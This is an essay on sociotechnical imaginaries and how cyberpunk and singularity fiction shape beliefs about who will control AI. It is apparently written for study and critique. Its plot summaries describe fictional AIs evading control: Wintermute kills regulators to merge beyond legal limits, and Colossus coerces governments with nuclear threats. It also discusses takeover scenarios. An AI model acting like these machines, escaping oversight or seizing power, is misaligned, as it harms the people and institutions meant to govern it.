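# How Fiction About Corporate-Run Futures Shapes Beliefs About Who Will Govern AI

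## What a sociotechnical imaginary is, and when a story becomes one

Cyberpunk is a branch of science fiction that took shape in the 1980s; its best-known early work is William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* (1984). The genre usually features megacorporations, fictional companies so large that they rival or replace governments. In singularity stories, a related genre, AI improves itself so fast that human institutions lose control, and power often ends up with whichever project or machine reached that point first. Some writers present this plot as a novel, others as a forecast.

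Both families include a ready answer to who will control advanced AI. Outside fiction, this is a question of AI governance, meaning the laws, institutions, company rules and informal powers that determine who builds AI, who uses it and on what terms.

A reader of cyberpunk may assume, without having argued the point, that private companies will own the most powerful AI. That assumption may have no effect, or it may make public control look hopeless, so that the reader doesn't care about a bill to regulate AI firms or goes to work for the firm that seems likely to win. The reader may also have got the idea from the news rather than from novels, since private companies do build the leading AI systems today.

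In science and technology studies (STS), the field that examines how science, technology and society shape one another, a sociotechnical imaginary is a future that a whole group shares and acts on. Cyberpunk does not qualify under the usual definition, and the reasons help show what a story has to do before it can affect who governs.

### Two definitions, six years apart

Sheila Jasanoff, a professor at the Harvard Kennedy School, developed the concept of sociotechnical imaginaries with Sang-Hyun Kim. They thought that science and technology studies had paid too little attention to how people outside science promote and receive science, and so had little to offer on political power. *Containing the Atom* (Jasanoff and Kim, 2009) defined sociotechnical imaginaries as "collectively imagined forms of social life and social order" that show up in how a country designs and carries out "nation-specific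 scientific and/or technological projects". This definition covers only nations.

Jasanoff revised the definition in her introduction to *Dreamscapes of Modernity* (2015), Jasanoff and Kim's collection of case studies. She now defined imaginaries as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures". These visions are based on shared ideas of how people should live together, which their holders think are "attainable through, and supportive of, advances in science and technology".

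The 2015 definition no longer refers to the nation. Corporations, social movements and professional societies can now have imaginaries, and one chapter of the book is about the agricultural company Syngenta and Golden Rice, a genetically modified crop. A discussion of an AI company's imaginary therefore needs this definition. The wider definition also comes with explicit conditions. An imaginary can begin as one person's vision, but Jasanoff calls it an imaginary only once it is "communally adopted", a threshold that the sociologist Mark Carrigan quotes and then disputes in *The voyages of concepts*.

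The book's chapter on Cecil Rhodes shows how a personal vision can become a collective imaginary. According to Matthew Paskins's review for the British Society for Literature and Science (BSLS), Rhodes envisioned mining, agriculture and buildings that kept bodies apart, and the imaginary that grew from this supplied the infrastructure of South Africa's racist state in the twentieth century. Rhodes was a mining magnate whose chartered company governed territory, so the case is closer to cyberpunk than most of the others in the book.

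### Nuclear power in the United States and South Korea

*Containing the Atom* (2009) compares two countries that both tied their nuclear power programmes to national identity but pictured the technology very differently. In the United States, the state presented itself as the responsible regulator of a technology that might get out of control, and its central idea was "containment". In South Korea, the central idea was "atoms for development", and the state imported the technology and made it part of a programme to make the country rich. These details fit the later 2015 definition well and help make each of its phrases concrete.

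A sociotechnical imaginary includes a *desirable future*. American officials imagined a country that enjoyed nuclear energy while the government kept the risk of disaster under control. For Park Chung Hee, who led South Korea's military regime, the desirable future was national economic growth through science.

*Institutionally stabilized* means that the vision is built into arrangements that outlast a speech. Park's authoritarian constitution of 1972 added an article saying the state should promote the national economy, and science and technology for that goal. South Korea's rules on accidents also differed from American ones. In 1975 South Korean law capped liability at 3 billion won, about $6.2 million. By 2001 the cap had risen to 50 billion won, still far below the American total of $10 billion.

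An imaginary is *publicly performed* when people act it out where others can see. President Eisenhower did this in his "Atoms for Peace" address to the United Nations in 1953, as did President Syngman Rhee at an Atoms for Peace exhibition in Seoul three years later. A less obvious example is the U.S. Department of Energy's plan to put "permanent markers" at a waste repository in New Mexico, which performs containment for people in the far future by warning them not to break in by accident.

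The phrase *collectively held* is the hardest to pin down. The article's best evidence on it concerns opponents of nuclear power. South Koreans, including many anti-nuclear activists, generally welcomed a project to supply North Korea with reactors of a South Korean standard design. They expected it to ease tension and hardship on the peninsula. People who disliked the technology could still share the vision of what it was for.

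Jasanoff and Kim argue that these two imaginaries underlay very different responses to the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl and to the spread of the anti-nuclear movement. That is plausible, and the comparison helps make sense of each country's conduct, but it is weaker as proof of cause. South Korea was also poorer, under military rule for much of the period and dependent on imported reactors. Any of these might have produced lax liability rules without a shared vision, and two cases are too few to separate the possible causes.

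### What an imaginary is not

The megacorporation can serve as a running example, because the same picture of company rule can turn up in several quite different forms.

In film, the corporate-run future is a trope that audiences recognise at once. In *Step Into the Free and Infinite Laboratory of the Mind*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, the founder of Arizona State University's Center for Science and the Imagination recalls seeing science fiction stories as "a kind of collective shorthand" that gives a crowd a shared understanding before the real discussion begins. People can use this shorthand without believing the stories.

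The trope becomes a narrative when it is told as a chain of causes, in which states go broke, firms buy up the police, and citizens turn into customers. *The Sociotechnical Imaginaries Project*, from Harvard's Program on Science, Technology and Society, distinguishes imaginaries from "master narratives", the grand stories societies tell about themselves, because imaginaries look more to the future and rely less on historical memory. It also distinguishes them from policy agendas, which are more explicit, more tied to particular goals, and easier to hold politicians accountable for.

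Suppose a consultancy publishes a forecast in which three firms control all advanced AI by 2035, and investors move money accordingly. STS scholars would call the forecast an expectation. Mads Borup and colleagues defined expectations in 2006 as "real-time representations of future technological situations and capabilities". The sociology of expectations studies how such statements attract attention, justify investment and build support for a technology. *Shaping the future*, a review of 306 papers on imaginaries by Hendriks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne (2025), illustrates the difference between an expectation and an imaginary with Industry 4.0, the German campaign for digitally connected factories. Companies used the campaign to raise expectations about efficient processes and new services. The imaginary was the larger vision of Germany's industrial future and the country's place in the world.

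This technical sense of "expectation" is awkward because in everyday English an expectation is something a person thinks likely, whether or not anyone announces it. The everyday sense is the one that matters for public opinion, and it is different from imagination, which is what a person can picture. Almost anyone who has seen a cyberpunk film can imagine companies ruling, but that doesn't show how many people expect it.

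If a circle of founders and investors drew up plans for a city that a company would run with its own AI, and wanted to live there, that would be a vanguard vision. Stephen Hilgartner introduced the term in a 2015 study of synthetic biology for futures that small groups close to a technology promote before wider society has accepted them. How far the visions of AI companies have spread is also an open question. Some vanguard visions never win over the wider public. Hendriks and colleagues describe research on Sweden, where negative emissions technologies, which take carbon dioxide out of the air, won solid backing from technical experts and some policymakers but left the wider public largely unmoved. A vision can stay in official plans for years without wide public support.

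### Can a dystopia be an imaginary?

A typical cyberpunk novel does not meet the 2015 definition, because hardly anyone would want to live in the future it describes and no ministry, law or company charter is based on it. Being famous doesn't make the novel qualify, since millions of people may know about that future without holding it as a goal.

Jasanoff also uses the term more loosely. Elsewhere in the 2015 book, she defines imaginaries as visions of desirable futures "(or of resistance against the undesirable)". *Capturing the invisible. Sociotechnical imaginaries of energy. The critical overview* (Rudek, 2021) quotes the passage in full, and CASTAC (2024), an anthropology blog, uses it to discuss Dutch faith in engineering against the sea. Jasanoff also calls science fiction "a repository of sociotechnical imaginaries" and says the stories may be "utopic or dystopic", in an extract reproduced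 in *Science Fiction, Technology, Technoscience, Innovation* (Walton, 2022). The most sensible way to reconcile these remarks with the definition is to take "repository" literally. A novel stores pictures of possible futures, and one of these enters politics only after a group commits itself to it.

This could happen to a corporate dystopia in two ways. One is that some group comes to like it, seeing a well-run city with no politicians where the novelist saw tyranny. *What fiction does within and outside technoscience* (Belsunces Gonçalves and Mehnert, 2026) describes how technology leaders who borrow from fiction tend to keep the gadget and discard the social criticism. Its example is the gesture-controlled computer in the film *Minority Report*. On screen, the computer is science fiction. Once engineers cite it to explain what they are building, it becomes what the paper calls a fictional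 technofuture. When it enters prototypes or research roadmaps, it acts on the world as a "sociotechnical fiction", an invented thing that experts treat as if it were already fact.

But a form of government is harder to build than a gadget. For company rule to become an imaginary, its admirers would have to win over people outside their own circle, secure charters, contracts and courts that accept the company's law, and publicly celebrate the arrangement as a good way to live. Paskins reports that Jasanoff, in the conclusion to the 2015 book, describes imaginaries as usually starting in an elite group, becoming embedded in things and institutions, often meeting resistance, and then extending to new places.

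The other way is through resistance. People may dread the megacorporation so much that they build institutions to prevent it, and their shared vision becomes a democratic order that keeps powerful companies in check. American nuclear containment centred on fear of a runaway technology, and the 2015 book has a chapter on Austria, where keeping certain technologies out became part of national identity. For AI, an antitrust law or a publicly owned laboratory could play the same part if its supporters justified it by pointing to corporate dystopias, though the novel would then supply only an example of what to avoid.

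One case fits neither wording. People could come to think company rule likely, dislike it and do nothing. No group wants this future and nobody organises against it, so it is only a widespread expectation in the everyday sense, not an imaginary. Someone who looked only for imaginaries would miss this case, yet it may be the most important one. If enough voters and officials give up on public control because they think it hopeless, their belief could become a self-fulfilling prophecy, a belief that causes the actions which make it true.

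### Criticisms of the concept

The most common complaint is that the concept is vague. Rudek reviewed 135 abstracts and then 43 articles on energy, and found the concept hard to capture. Rudek objects that the definition does not explain why or how particular imaginaries become collective, or how anyone could measure their effects. Carrigan adds that the conditions in the 2015 definition must vary independently. A vision may have strong institutional support but little public support, as in the Swedish case, or the reverse, and it is unclear whether the two are the same kind of thing. Carrigan also suspects that the word "communal" makes the definition circular. If analysts call a vision communal because it has spread, they cannot then say it spread because it is communal.

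Jasanoff in effect replies that without a threshold, "any and every act of projection or prediction" would count as an imaginary. This is a fair defence of having some threshold, but it doesn't answer Carrigan's question about where the threshold lies. A workable response is to ask how far each condition holds separately, instead of whether something is an imaginary.

A related worry is that claims about imaginaries are hard to falsify. If an analyst infers a nation's imaginary from its nuclear policy and then uses that imaginary to explain the policy, no evidence could contradict the explanation. Harvard's Program on Science, Technology and Society offers a partial answer. It says its comparative method "does not necessarily attempt to establish causal connections" that hold across cases, but aims to interpret how people give meaning to nations and technologies. This defends the concept,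 but anyone who accepts it cannot cite the literature on imaginaries as evidence that stories change outcomes, because most of that research was not designed to test causes.

Scholars have also extended the concept from nations to firms, though Paskins notes that most chapters of the 2015 book still follow national lines, even though its introduction allows for more. A state can tax, legislate and suppress dissent, and a company mostly cannot, so a company's imaginary may be little more than a marketing plan that its staff support. Defenders can reply that companies now shape technology as much as many states do, and that a concept confined to nations would leave them out. The term has also spread widely. The 306 papers that Hendriks and colleagues reviewed appeared in 150 journals, 105 of which had published only one of them, and they warn that scholars who apply the concept repeatedly can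 cut it off from its theoretical roots. They also found fewer than ten studies of historical imaginaries. A vision can take decades to move from a book to an institution, and few researchers in this tradition have studied periods that long.

The concept of a sociotechnical imaginary describes a powerful shared future well once it exists, but it explains poorly how a story might help to produce one. This is its most serious gap for studying the influence of fiction, and Jasanoff and Kim acknowledged it at the start. In a footnote to *Containing the Atom*, they wrote that mass media and popular culture play "critically important roles" in forming imaginaries, but left them outside the article's scope. The 2015 book did little to fill the gap. Paskins found it "strikingly uninterested in the materials and mechanisms of cultural mediation", that is, in how watching films or reading novels contributes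 to a shared vision.

### From story to outcome

That missing part has to come from close reading, surveys, experiments, interviews and histories. Fiction about corporate-run futures can change who governs AI only if five things are true.

1. Stories depict corporate control of powerful technology, AI included.
2. Audiences absorb the picture, well enough to recognise it and call it to mind.
3. Beliefs change, so that people think corporate control likelier, or more natural, than they would have thought without the stories.
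4. Actions change: people vote, invest, legislate or choose employers differently because of what they now believe.
5. Outcomes change, and different people or institutions end up in control of AI.

Evidence for one link is not evidence for the next. Ticket sales and polls about famous films help show whether audiences know a story, but someone can know *The Terminator* by heart without expecting its future to happen. Even a close match between what people believe and what novels contain is weak evidence that the novels shaped the beliefs. Jasanoff points out that science fiction writers take much of their material from present discontents. The novels and the beliefs may therefore both come from seeing real companies grow powerful. To show that a story influenced beliefs, a researcher needs to compare similar people who did and did not encounter it, or the same people before and after.

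Fiction could also change action in opposite directions. A legislator who has absorbed the idea of the megacorporation might conclude that resistance is pointless, or might draft a law to break up AI companies.

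## Corporate rule in cyberpunk fiction

The first of the five links is the easiest to check, because anyone can read the novels and watch the films. A government of some kind survives in most of the best-known cyberpunk works, although people tend to remember the genre as one in which companies have replaced governments. In *Neuromancer* and *Blade Runner*, arguably the two most famous, public police enforce harsh laws against AI that private companies built.

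So it helps to ask the same questions about each work: who owns the AI or other key technology, what the state still does, who enforces the rules, and whether anyone can change the arrangement.

### *Neuromancer*: private owners, public police

William Gibson's *Neuromancer* follows Case, a burnt-out hacker recruited for a heist by a mysterious employer who turns out to be an AI, Wintermute. According to EBSCO's *Neuromancer by William Gibson*, the family firm Tessier-Ashpool controls both Wintermute and Freeside, a space habitat for the rich. The firm also owns a second AI, Neuromancer, and its family members take turns in frozen sleep aboard Freeside.

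An international body, the Turing Registry, limits what the family can do with its AIs. It keeps track of every AI, and its agents have treaty powers to stop any AI from making itself smarter than the law allows. One character compares the safeguard to a shotgun wired to each AI's forehead. The family planned Wintermute and Neuromancer as two halves of one superintelligence, but the law forbids them to merge, so Wintermute hires criminals to help it do so.

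The Turing agents arrest Case on Freeside, but Wintermute kills them by taking over machines in the habitat, and the heist goes ahead. Case's team attacks the firm's defences with a Chinese military virus and presses the only family member who is awake for a password. The two AIs then merge.

*Neuromancer* tells an unusually specific story about how AI regulation could fail. The regulator is international, well informed and armed, but it loses because the AI can pay people who don't care about the law. The AI's owners lose too, because the merged AI belongs to nobody. When Case, the hacker it hired, asks whether it now runs the world, it replies that things aren't different, and he goes back to hacking with the money he was paid.

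Outside the Registry's narrow authority, companies hold nearly all the power. *Corporate Identity* (Reiss-Davis, 2005) quotes the novel on this point: "Power, in Case's world, meant corporate power." Gibson calls the great firms zaibatsus, after the family-controlled business groups of prewar Japan, and describes them as organisms with a kind of immortality. Assassins could kill a dozen executives and others would take their jobs. Gibson presents Tessier-Ashpool, which owns the novel's most important AI, as a throwback, a clan in a world of faceless firms that is closer to a decaying dynasty than to a megacorporation.

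Gibson also left the United States out of *Neuromancer* on purpose. In a 2004 introduction published by Random House, he recalled replacing the country with "some less dangerous combine of large corporations and city-states". The words "less dangerous" make it harder to read the novel as a plain warning about companies. During the Cold War, Gibson seems to have found company rule less frightening than a nuclear superpower.

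### *Snow Crash*: the state as one more franchise

The state is much weaker in Neal Stephenson's *Snow Crash* (1992). Hyperinflation and privatisation have reduced the American federal government to scattered office compounds, where rules govern even how staff share toilet paper. The CIA has merged with the Library of Congress and become a company that trades in information. Generals and admirals run competing private forces.

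In Neal Stephenson's *Snow Crash*, most people live in gated suburbs or in territories that businesses run as franchise chains. Mr. Lee's Greater Hong Kong is one such chain, and the Mafia, which also delivers pizza, runs another. Each territory has its own rules and guards, and private police firms patrol the suburbs under contract.

Control of the key technology, a shared virtual world called the metaverse, is more mixed than the reputation of Stephenson's novel suggests. A professional association of computer scientists sets the protocol, while L. Bob Rife, a television and fibre-optic billionaire, owns much of the network that carries it. The nearest thing to an AI is the Librarian, a program that can find and explain almost anything but can't think for itself.

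Residents have the power of customers, since they can leave one franchise for another, but nobody in the book has a vote that matters. When Rife tries to control people's minds with a virus that spreads through both bodies and computer screens, a freelance hacker, a teenage courier, the Mafia and Mr. Lee's security force stop him, so one group of businesses defeats another and the franchise system stays in place.

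### On screen

The films and series below cover nearly fifty years. In all of them a private company makes or controls the thinking machine.

| Work | Who owns the AI | What the state still does | Who enforces the rules | What changes by the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Alien* (1979) | "The Company", which employs the crew of a cargo ship and plants an android among them | Almost nothing on screen | The android, under a secret order that treats the crew as expendable | One crew member survives by blowing up the ship; the Company remains |
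| *Blade Runner* (1982) | The Tyrell Corporation, maker of artificial humans, or replicants | Bans replicants on Earth | City police, who kill any they find | A replicant kills Tyrell; the ban remains |
| *RoboCop* (1987) | Omni Consumer Products (OCP) | Detroit's city government still exists, but it is broke | The police, whom OCP runs under a contract with the city | One corrupt executive dies; the contract remains |
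| *Alien: Earth* (2025) | Prodigy, which puts the minds of dying children into artificial bodies | Five companies govern the planet | Company soldiers | The children in artificial bodies seize the company's island |
| *Murderbot* (2025) | An insurer that rents out security androids | Companies rule one region of space; self-governing planets lie outside it | Contracts and rented guards | One android goes free; the companies remain |

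*RoboCop* gives a clear account of how a company could gain public power. Detroit can't pay for its police, so it hands the department to OCP, a corporation whose executives want to clear the old city for a new development. OCP rebuilds a murdered officer as a cyborg and programs him with three directives to serve the public and uphold the law. A secret fourth directive shuts him down if he tries to arrest a senior OCP executive. At the climax, RoboCop has proof of a vice president's crimes but cannot act against him until the head of the company fires him. The directive and OCP's contract are both still in place when the film ends.

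In *Blade Runner*, the Tyrell Corporation profits from replicants, who work as slaves in space colonies, while the public pays for the police who hunt down any that reach Earth. This is AI regulation by lethal force, but it targets the replicants rather than the company that makes them.

The state has a smaller role in the two 2025 series than in *Blade Runner* or *RoboCop*, although two series are too few to establish a trend. *Murderbot* is the only one of the five to show a working alternative to corporate rule. The android's clients come from the Preservation Alliance, a group of planets outside company territory, and they treat the companies' rules as an odd local custom. Apple, which made *Murderbot*, will release a ten-episode adaptation of *Neuromancer* on 22 January 2027.

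### Where the megacorporation came from

Company rule in fiction is much older than cyberpunk. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", is about a firm on a remote island that holds the secret formula for artificial workers. States still exist, but they buy robots by the thousand and arm them as soldiers, so they depend on a product they can't make. The robots revolt and kill nearly everyone. The managers can't bargain with them because one of the island's residents has already burned the formula.

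Frederik Pohl and C. M. Kornbluth's *The Space Merchants* (1953) is closer to later cyberpunk. Advertising agencies run the world, and senators represent companies instead of states. The key technologies are persuasion and addictive ingredients in products. Law still exists, but firms can wage violent feuds if they give proper notice. The only organised opposition is an underground of conservationists, whose best hope is to leave for Venus. The novel satirises Madison Avenue in the early 1950s, and its idea of corporate government did not depend on a computer industry.

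Two later worries shaped the modern fictional megacorporation. The first was the political power of multinationals. In the early 1970s the US Senate investigated the telephone company ITT, whose executives had tried to keep Salvador Allende from power in Chile. Richard Barnet and Ronald Müller's *Global Reach* (1974) made the case against multinationals to a wide readership, and the United Nations set up a commission on them. Films soon took up the theme, including *Rollerball* (1975), in which companies have replaced nations, and *Alien* (1979).

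The other worry was Japan, whose firms were taking markets from American makers of cars and electronics by the early 1980s. In 1989 Sony bought Columbia Pictures and Mitsubishi Estate bought control of Rockefeller Center. Japanese signs and brand names fill Gibson's Chiba City and the Los Angeles of *Blade Runner*. Ron Cobb, who worked on *Alien*'s design, said that the Company's name, spelled Weylan-Yutani in that film, hinted that Britain had joined forces with the Japanese, who now built spaceships as well as cars. In *RoboCop 3* (1993) a Japanese conglomerate has taken over OCP and sends an android ninja to enforce its plans.

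Critics call this habit techno-Orientalism, an idea developed in the 1990s by the British media scholars David Morley and Kevin Robins. Older Orientalism pictured Asia as backward and exotic. In the newer version, Asia is the future, but its people still seem alien, and often machine-like and faceless. If some American readers in 1984 recoiled from the zaibatsu because it was Japanese, they may have learned little about the dangers of corporate power in general, and a domestic firm with the same power might not have alarmed them.

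The real zaibatsu also lacked the immortality that Gibson gave these firms. After 1945 the Allied occupation ordered the zaibatsu to dissolve and made their holding companies give up their shares. Some of the groups came back together in looser form, but the fictional company that no government could touch was still modeled on a kind of company that a government had broken up within living memory.

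### The forecast that failed and the one that looks closer

Japan did not become dominant. The Tokyo stock market peaked at the end of 1989, crashed, and did not return to that level until February 2024. Gibson also removed the United States from the novel but kept the Soviet Union, which dissolved seven years after publication. People cite *Neuromancer* as a forecast, but judging it as one may be unfair because Gibson has described the book as a portrait of the 1980s.

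The novel's portrayal of corporate power has aged better. In an *Aeon* essay excerpted by Longreads, Ali Rıza Taşkale points out that Gibson, by his own admission, missed the relatively open internet of the 1990s and 2000s, when a teenager in a bedroom could outcompete large firms. Taşkale argues that Google, Meta and Amazon have since brought the internet much closer to the novel's version. In the Museum of Science Fiction's *Journal of Science Fiction* (2026), Francois Zammit goes further, comparing today's technology companies to Gibson's zaibatsus, and Peter Thiel, Jeff Bezos and Mark Zuckerberg to the corporate overlords of the *Blade Runner* films.

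Today's largest technology companies most resemble cyberpunk corporations in their control over infrastructure. A few companies decide what billions of people may post, buy and search for, and they enforce those decisions themselves. The resemblance is otherwise weak, because these companies have no armies or territory of their own and they answer to courts. In August 2024 an American federal judge found that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. A year later the same judge declined to make the company sell its Chrome browser. Neither *Neuromancer* nor *Snow Crash* has a close equivalent to a state that holds real authority over corporations and chooses to use it lightly.

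There is also a selection problem, because out of decades of novels, people remember the ones that seem to have come true. A prediction as loose as "companies will be very powerful" is also hard to get wrong.

### What researchers have counted

Finding out how often fiction puts companies in charge of AI requires counting across many works, not just a handful of famous titles. Two research teams have come close to doing this.

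*Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction* (Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues, 2022) examines 115 fictional AIs, which six critics and one writer from the Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers of Japan chose for their variety, social impact and originality. Of these, 93 first appeared in novels, 12 in comics, seven in films and three in plays; 55 are from Japan and 52 from the United States. The team recorded 20 factors for each AI. Two experts used a five-point scale to score the factors that could be rated numerically, and they agreed closely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement). The nine main factors include friendliness to humans, consciousness, language ability and connection to a network.

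A clustering method, which groups items with similar scores, sorted the AIs into four types: 46 human-like characters, 26 "buddies" such as intelligent vehicles, 25 pieces of infrastructure and 18 simple machines. The infrastructure group matters most for questions of governance because it contains AIs that run facilities and networks. None of its AIs dates from before 1970, and their average year of publication is 1994. The group includes Wintermute and Skynet, the military system that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. It nevertheless scored 0.82 out of 1 for friendliness, almost the same as the human-like characters.

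None of the 20 factors records who owns the AI or who regulates it. The nearest is "maker", which measures how many people or organisations took part in creating it. Another factor, independence from humans, measures autonomy, so an AI that obeys a company and one that obeys a ministry could score alike. The team left both out of the nine main factors because they didn't suit a numerical scale. The data classify Wintermute as an intelligent, networked facility but omit its owner, Tessier-Ashpool, and the Turing police, who regulate AI. Osawa and colleagues seem aware of the gap, since their questions for future work include whether a story treats people as able to govern themselves or as in need of monitoring. They also warn that their sample leans towards Japan and America and that their results show correlation, not cause.

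The other study began with policy in mind. It came from AI Policy Futures, a joint project of Arizona State University's Center for Science and the Imagination and the Open Technology Institute at New America, a Washington think tank. The Hewlett Foundation funded the project, according to the center's *AI Policy Futures* page. At the launch, the organisers complained that fiction wasn't keeping up with real AI and kept recycling *I, Robot* and *The Terminator*, according to Arizona State University's *Center for Science and the Imagination and Open Technology Institute launch* (2018).

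Hudson, Finn and Wylie (2023) interviewed technologists, science fiction writers and other experts, held a workshop, and led an analysis of almost 100 recent science fiction stories about AI, from which they built a preliminary taxonomy. The work also contributed to six new stories, which *Slate* published with response essays in 2019 and 2020. *What can science fiction tell us about the future of artificial intelligence* reports their main finding, that AI remains ambiguous in both policy and culture. People struggle to say where a machine intelligence begins and ends and how far it acts for itself, which makes it hard to govern.

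That finding describes what AI is, and the abstract reports no tally of who owns or regulates it. The published chart from a third survey, of film and television, has the same limit. The chart, shown in Sci-fi Interfaces' *Untold AI video*, links each work to the lessons viewers might take from it and ranks the lessons by severity.

No one has counted how many fictional AIs belong to companies, how many answer to a public authority, or how many stories end with someone different in control. The common claim that science fiction mostly shows companies in charge of AI is an impression from famous examples and could be wrong. Skynet, probably the best-known dangerous AI, is a military system. Osawa and colleagues already have a summary of each work, so two raters could fill this gap with little work by adding an owner and a regulator to each of the 115 entries using the same procedure.

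### Warning, or practice in living with it?

Critics disagree about how cyberpunk treats corporate rule, but the usual view is that the genre protests against it. On this reading, its writers took the deregulation and widening inequality of the 1980s to an extreme and made the result ugly. Zammit, in an article for the Museum of Science Fiction, describes the genre as a critique of neoliberalism, the doctrine that markets should do much of what governments do. Taşkale agrees that *Neuromancer* was a warning, and blames Silicon Valley for using it as a "product roadmap".

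Caroline Alphin, a political theorist whose *Neoliberalism and Cyberpunk Science Fiction* (2021) Zammit discusses at length, argues that the genre also helps to produce what it describes. In her view, the novels give neoliberalism an image of its own future, and readers grow used to that image. Zammit accepts much of this and compares cyberspace in Gibson's novels to the free market as the economist Friedrich Hayek described it, an order that nobody designed and nobody can steer. Hackers in the novels treat cyberspace as sailors treat the sea. Readers who accept that picture may come to see corporate power as a natural force that nobody controls.

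The plots support Alphin's view more than Taşkale allows. Hardly anyone in *Neuromancer* resists corporate dominance, though Taşkale writes that it was the disaster to resist. Case works for whoever pays. The one community that lives apart from the companies, the Rastafarian space colony Zion, helps with the heist, and the critic Tom Moylan has faulted Gibson for limiting such outsiders to helping. Similarly, in the works in the table, someone escapes or an executive dies, but the companies stay in power. Viewers see that company rule is cruel but learn almost nothing about how to end it.

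Alphin's stronger claim, that the fiction shapes real institutions, has less support. Zammit illustrates it with the spread of special economic zones such as Shenzhen, of which the historian Quinn Slobodian has identified more than 5,400. But the Chinese government created the Shenzhen zone in 1980, four years before *Neuromancer* came out. Zammit also cites the privatisation of the internet, but American policy at the time offers an ordinary explanation. In 1995 the National Science Foundation, a US government agency, shut down the public network that had carried the internet's traffic and left the job to private firms. Public control was possible, since two of the computer networks Zammit mentions, Chile's Project Cybersyn and France's Minitel, were designed and run by the state.

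In that history, officials made decisions they could have made differently, and most cyberpunk leaves such decisions out. Gibson never explains how the zaibatsus got their power. *RoboCop* is the exception among the older works, because company rule in the film begins with a contract, which a city can refuse to sign.

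## Who holds power in singularity stories

In *RoboCop*, Detroit could have refused the contract because officials had time to read it. Nobody has that time in a singularity story, where the change takes months or even hours and someone or something takes control before a legislature can meet. The plot draws heavily on a few essays that their authors meant as serious forecasts, and each author had views about who would be in charge.

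### The intelligence explosion

The British statistician Irving John Good gave the classic account of the mechanism behind the singularity. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the claim that human survival "depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine", meaning a machine far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

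I. J. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, the documentary film-maker James Barrat complains that writers who quote the passage usually leave out this condition. He also quotes Good's prediction that people would fear, respect and perhaps love such machines, an idea Good thought "worthy of emphasis outside of science fiction".

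Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, made "singularity" the usual name for the event. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, he predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He chose the word because existing models of the world would stop working at that point. He wrote that novelists who tried to extrapolate carefully had run into this problem early, as "an opaque wall across the future".

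In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001), later a director of engineering at Google, plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. That speed doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. He expected people to merge with their machines as this growth continued, and defined the singularity as change so fast and deep that it ruptures human history.

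### Before, during and after

Good (1962) said more about politics in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter published three years before his famous paper. He wanted a single machine "under the control of the United Nations", because rival machines might come into conflict. If America and Russia each built one, he expected the two machines to confer, perhaps by satellite, and merge. He called this "a possible route to world government" and guessed that it would happen in 1978. In his view, people would still give the robots orders, while the main machines offered political and economic advice.

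Good's famous 1965 passage does not mention the United Nations, and control depends on whether the machine is docile. By 1998 he was even more pessimistic. Barrat found biographical notes, written for an award ceremony that year, in which Good suspected that "survival" in the opening sentence of his 1965 paper should read "extinction". He now thought international competition would stop people from preventing a machine takeover. In his 1962 account, that competition had led to world government.

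In Vinge's essay, governments are still in office before the singularity but can't stop it. He wrote that the work would continue even if all of them were in deadly fear of it. Nobody is in charge during the singularity, and the researchers may be as surprised as anyone. He imagines them protesting, "But all our previous models were catatonic!" The human era is over a month or two later, or even a day or two later. The outcomes he considers range from extinction to life among "benevolent gods".

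Vinge had hoped that amplifying human intelligence, through better computers, networks and interfaces, would be safer than building separate intelligent machines. One of his readers pointed out that amplified individuals would form "a rather sinister elite". This is the only place in the essay where some humans might end up ruling the rest, and he treats it mainly as a problem of human aggression.

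Kurzweil gives governments an even smaller role. He told Lev-Ram (2017), in *Why Futurist Ray Kurzweil Isn’t Worried About Technology Stealing Your Job*, that decisions in Washington and other capitals have "no impact on the basic trends", and that two world wars and the Great Depression did not disrupt the smooth curves of technology. In the 2001 essay he wrote that progress "will literally get out of our control". But he doesn't think a foreign power will rule humanity, because he sees the new intelligence as a continuation of human civilisation. He expects superhuman minds to look like "transcendent servants" to people who stay as they are.

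He also rejects the usual film plot, in which one or two groups fight over "the AI". In his 2014 TIME column *Don’t Fear Artificial Intelligence*, he wrote that AI was already in "1 billion or 2 billion hands". That is true of using AI, but a person with a smartphone doesn't decide what a company's model will do or who else may have it.

In his *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, questioned Kurzweil's claim that AI would reflect human values "because it will be us". Hibbard asked which of us, and answered "The wealthy and powerful initially", with everyone else included later if that group allowed it. Kurzweil (2024) gives politics a larger role in *The Promise and Peril of AI*. He still trusts the market to test each step towards superintelligence, but he expects military powers to race for it. He calls protecting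 human governance the most important safety measure and wants AI's powers "broadly distributed", but he doesn't explain how a government that can't affect the trends would distribute those powers.

### Four pictures of who ends up on top

The machine rules in many of the films. D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), filmed in 1970, closely resembles Good's 1962 proposal. An American defence computer discovers its Soviet counterpart, the two link up, and the joint machine uses nuclear missiles to make both governments obey, creating a world government that nobody chose. It is unclear whether Jones had read Good.

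In other stories, power goes to whichever project reaches superintelligence first, as it nearly does in the scenario AI 2027. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "singleton" for this concentration of power. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". That agency must be able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its territory, including taxes and who holds land.

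Bostrom's definition of a singleton is hard to meet, because it requires a single decision-making agency at the highest level of the world order. A company that has the best AI in the world but still pays tax and loses court cases is a market leader, not a singleton. Competing megacorporations aren't a singleton either, because no single authority is above them. A singleton also doesn't have to be a company or a machine, since a democratic world republic or a world dictatorship would count.

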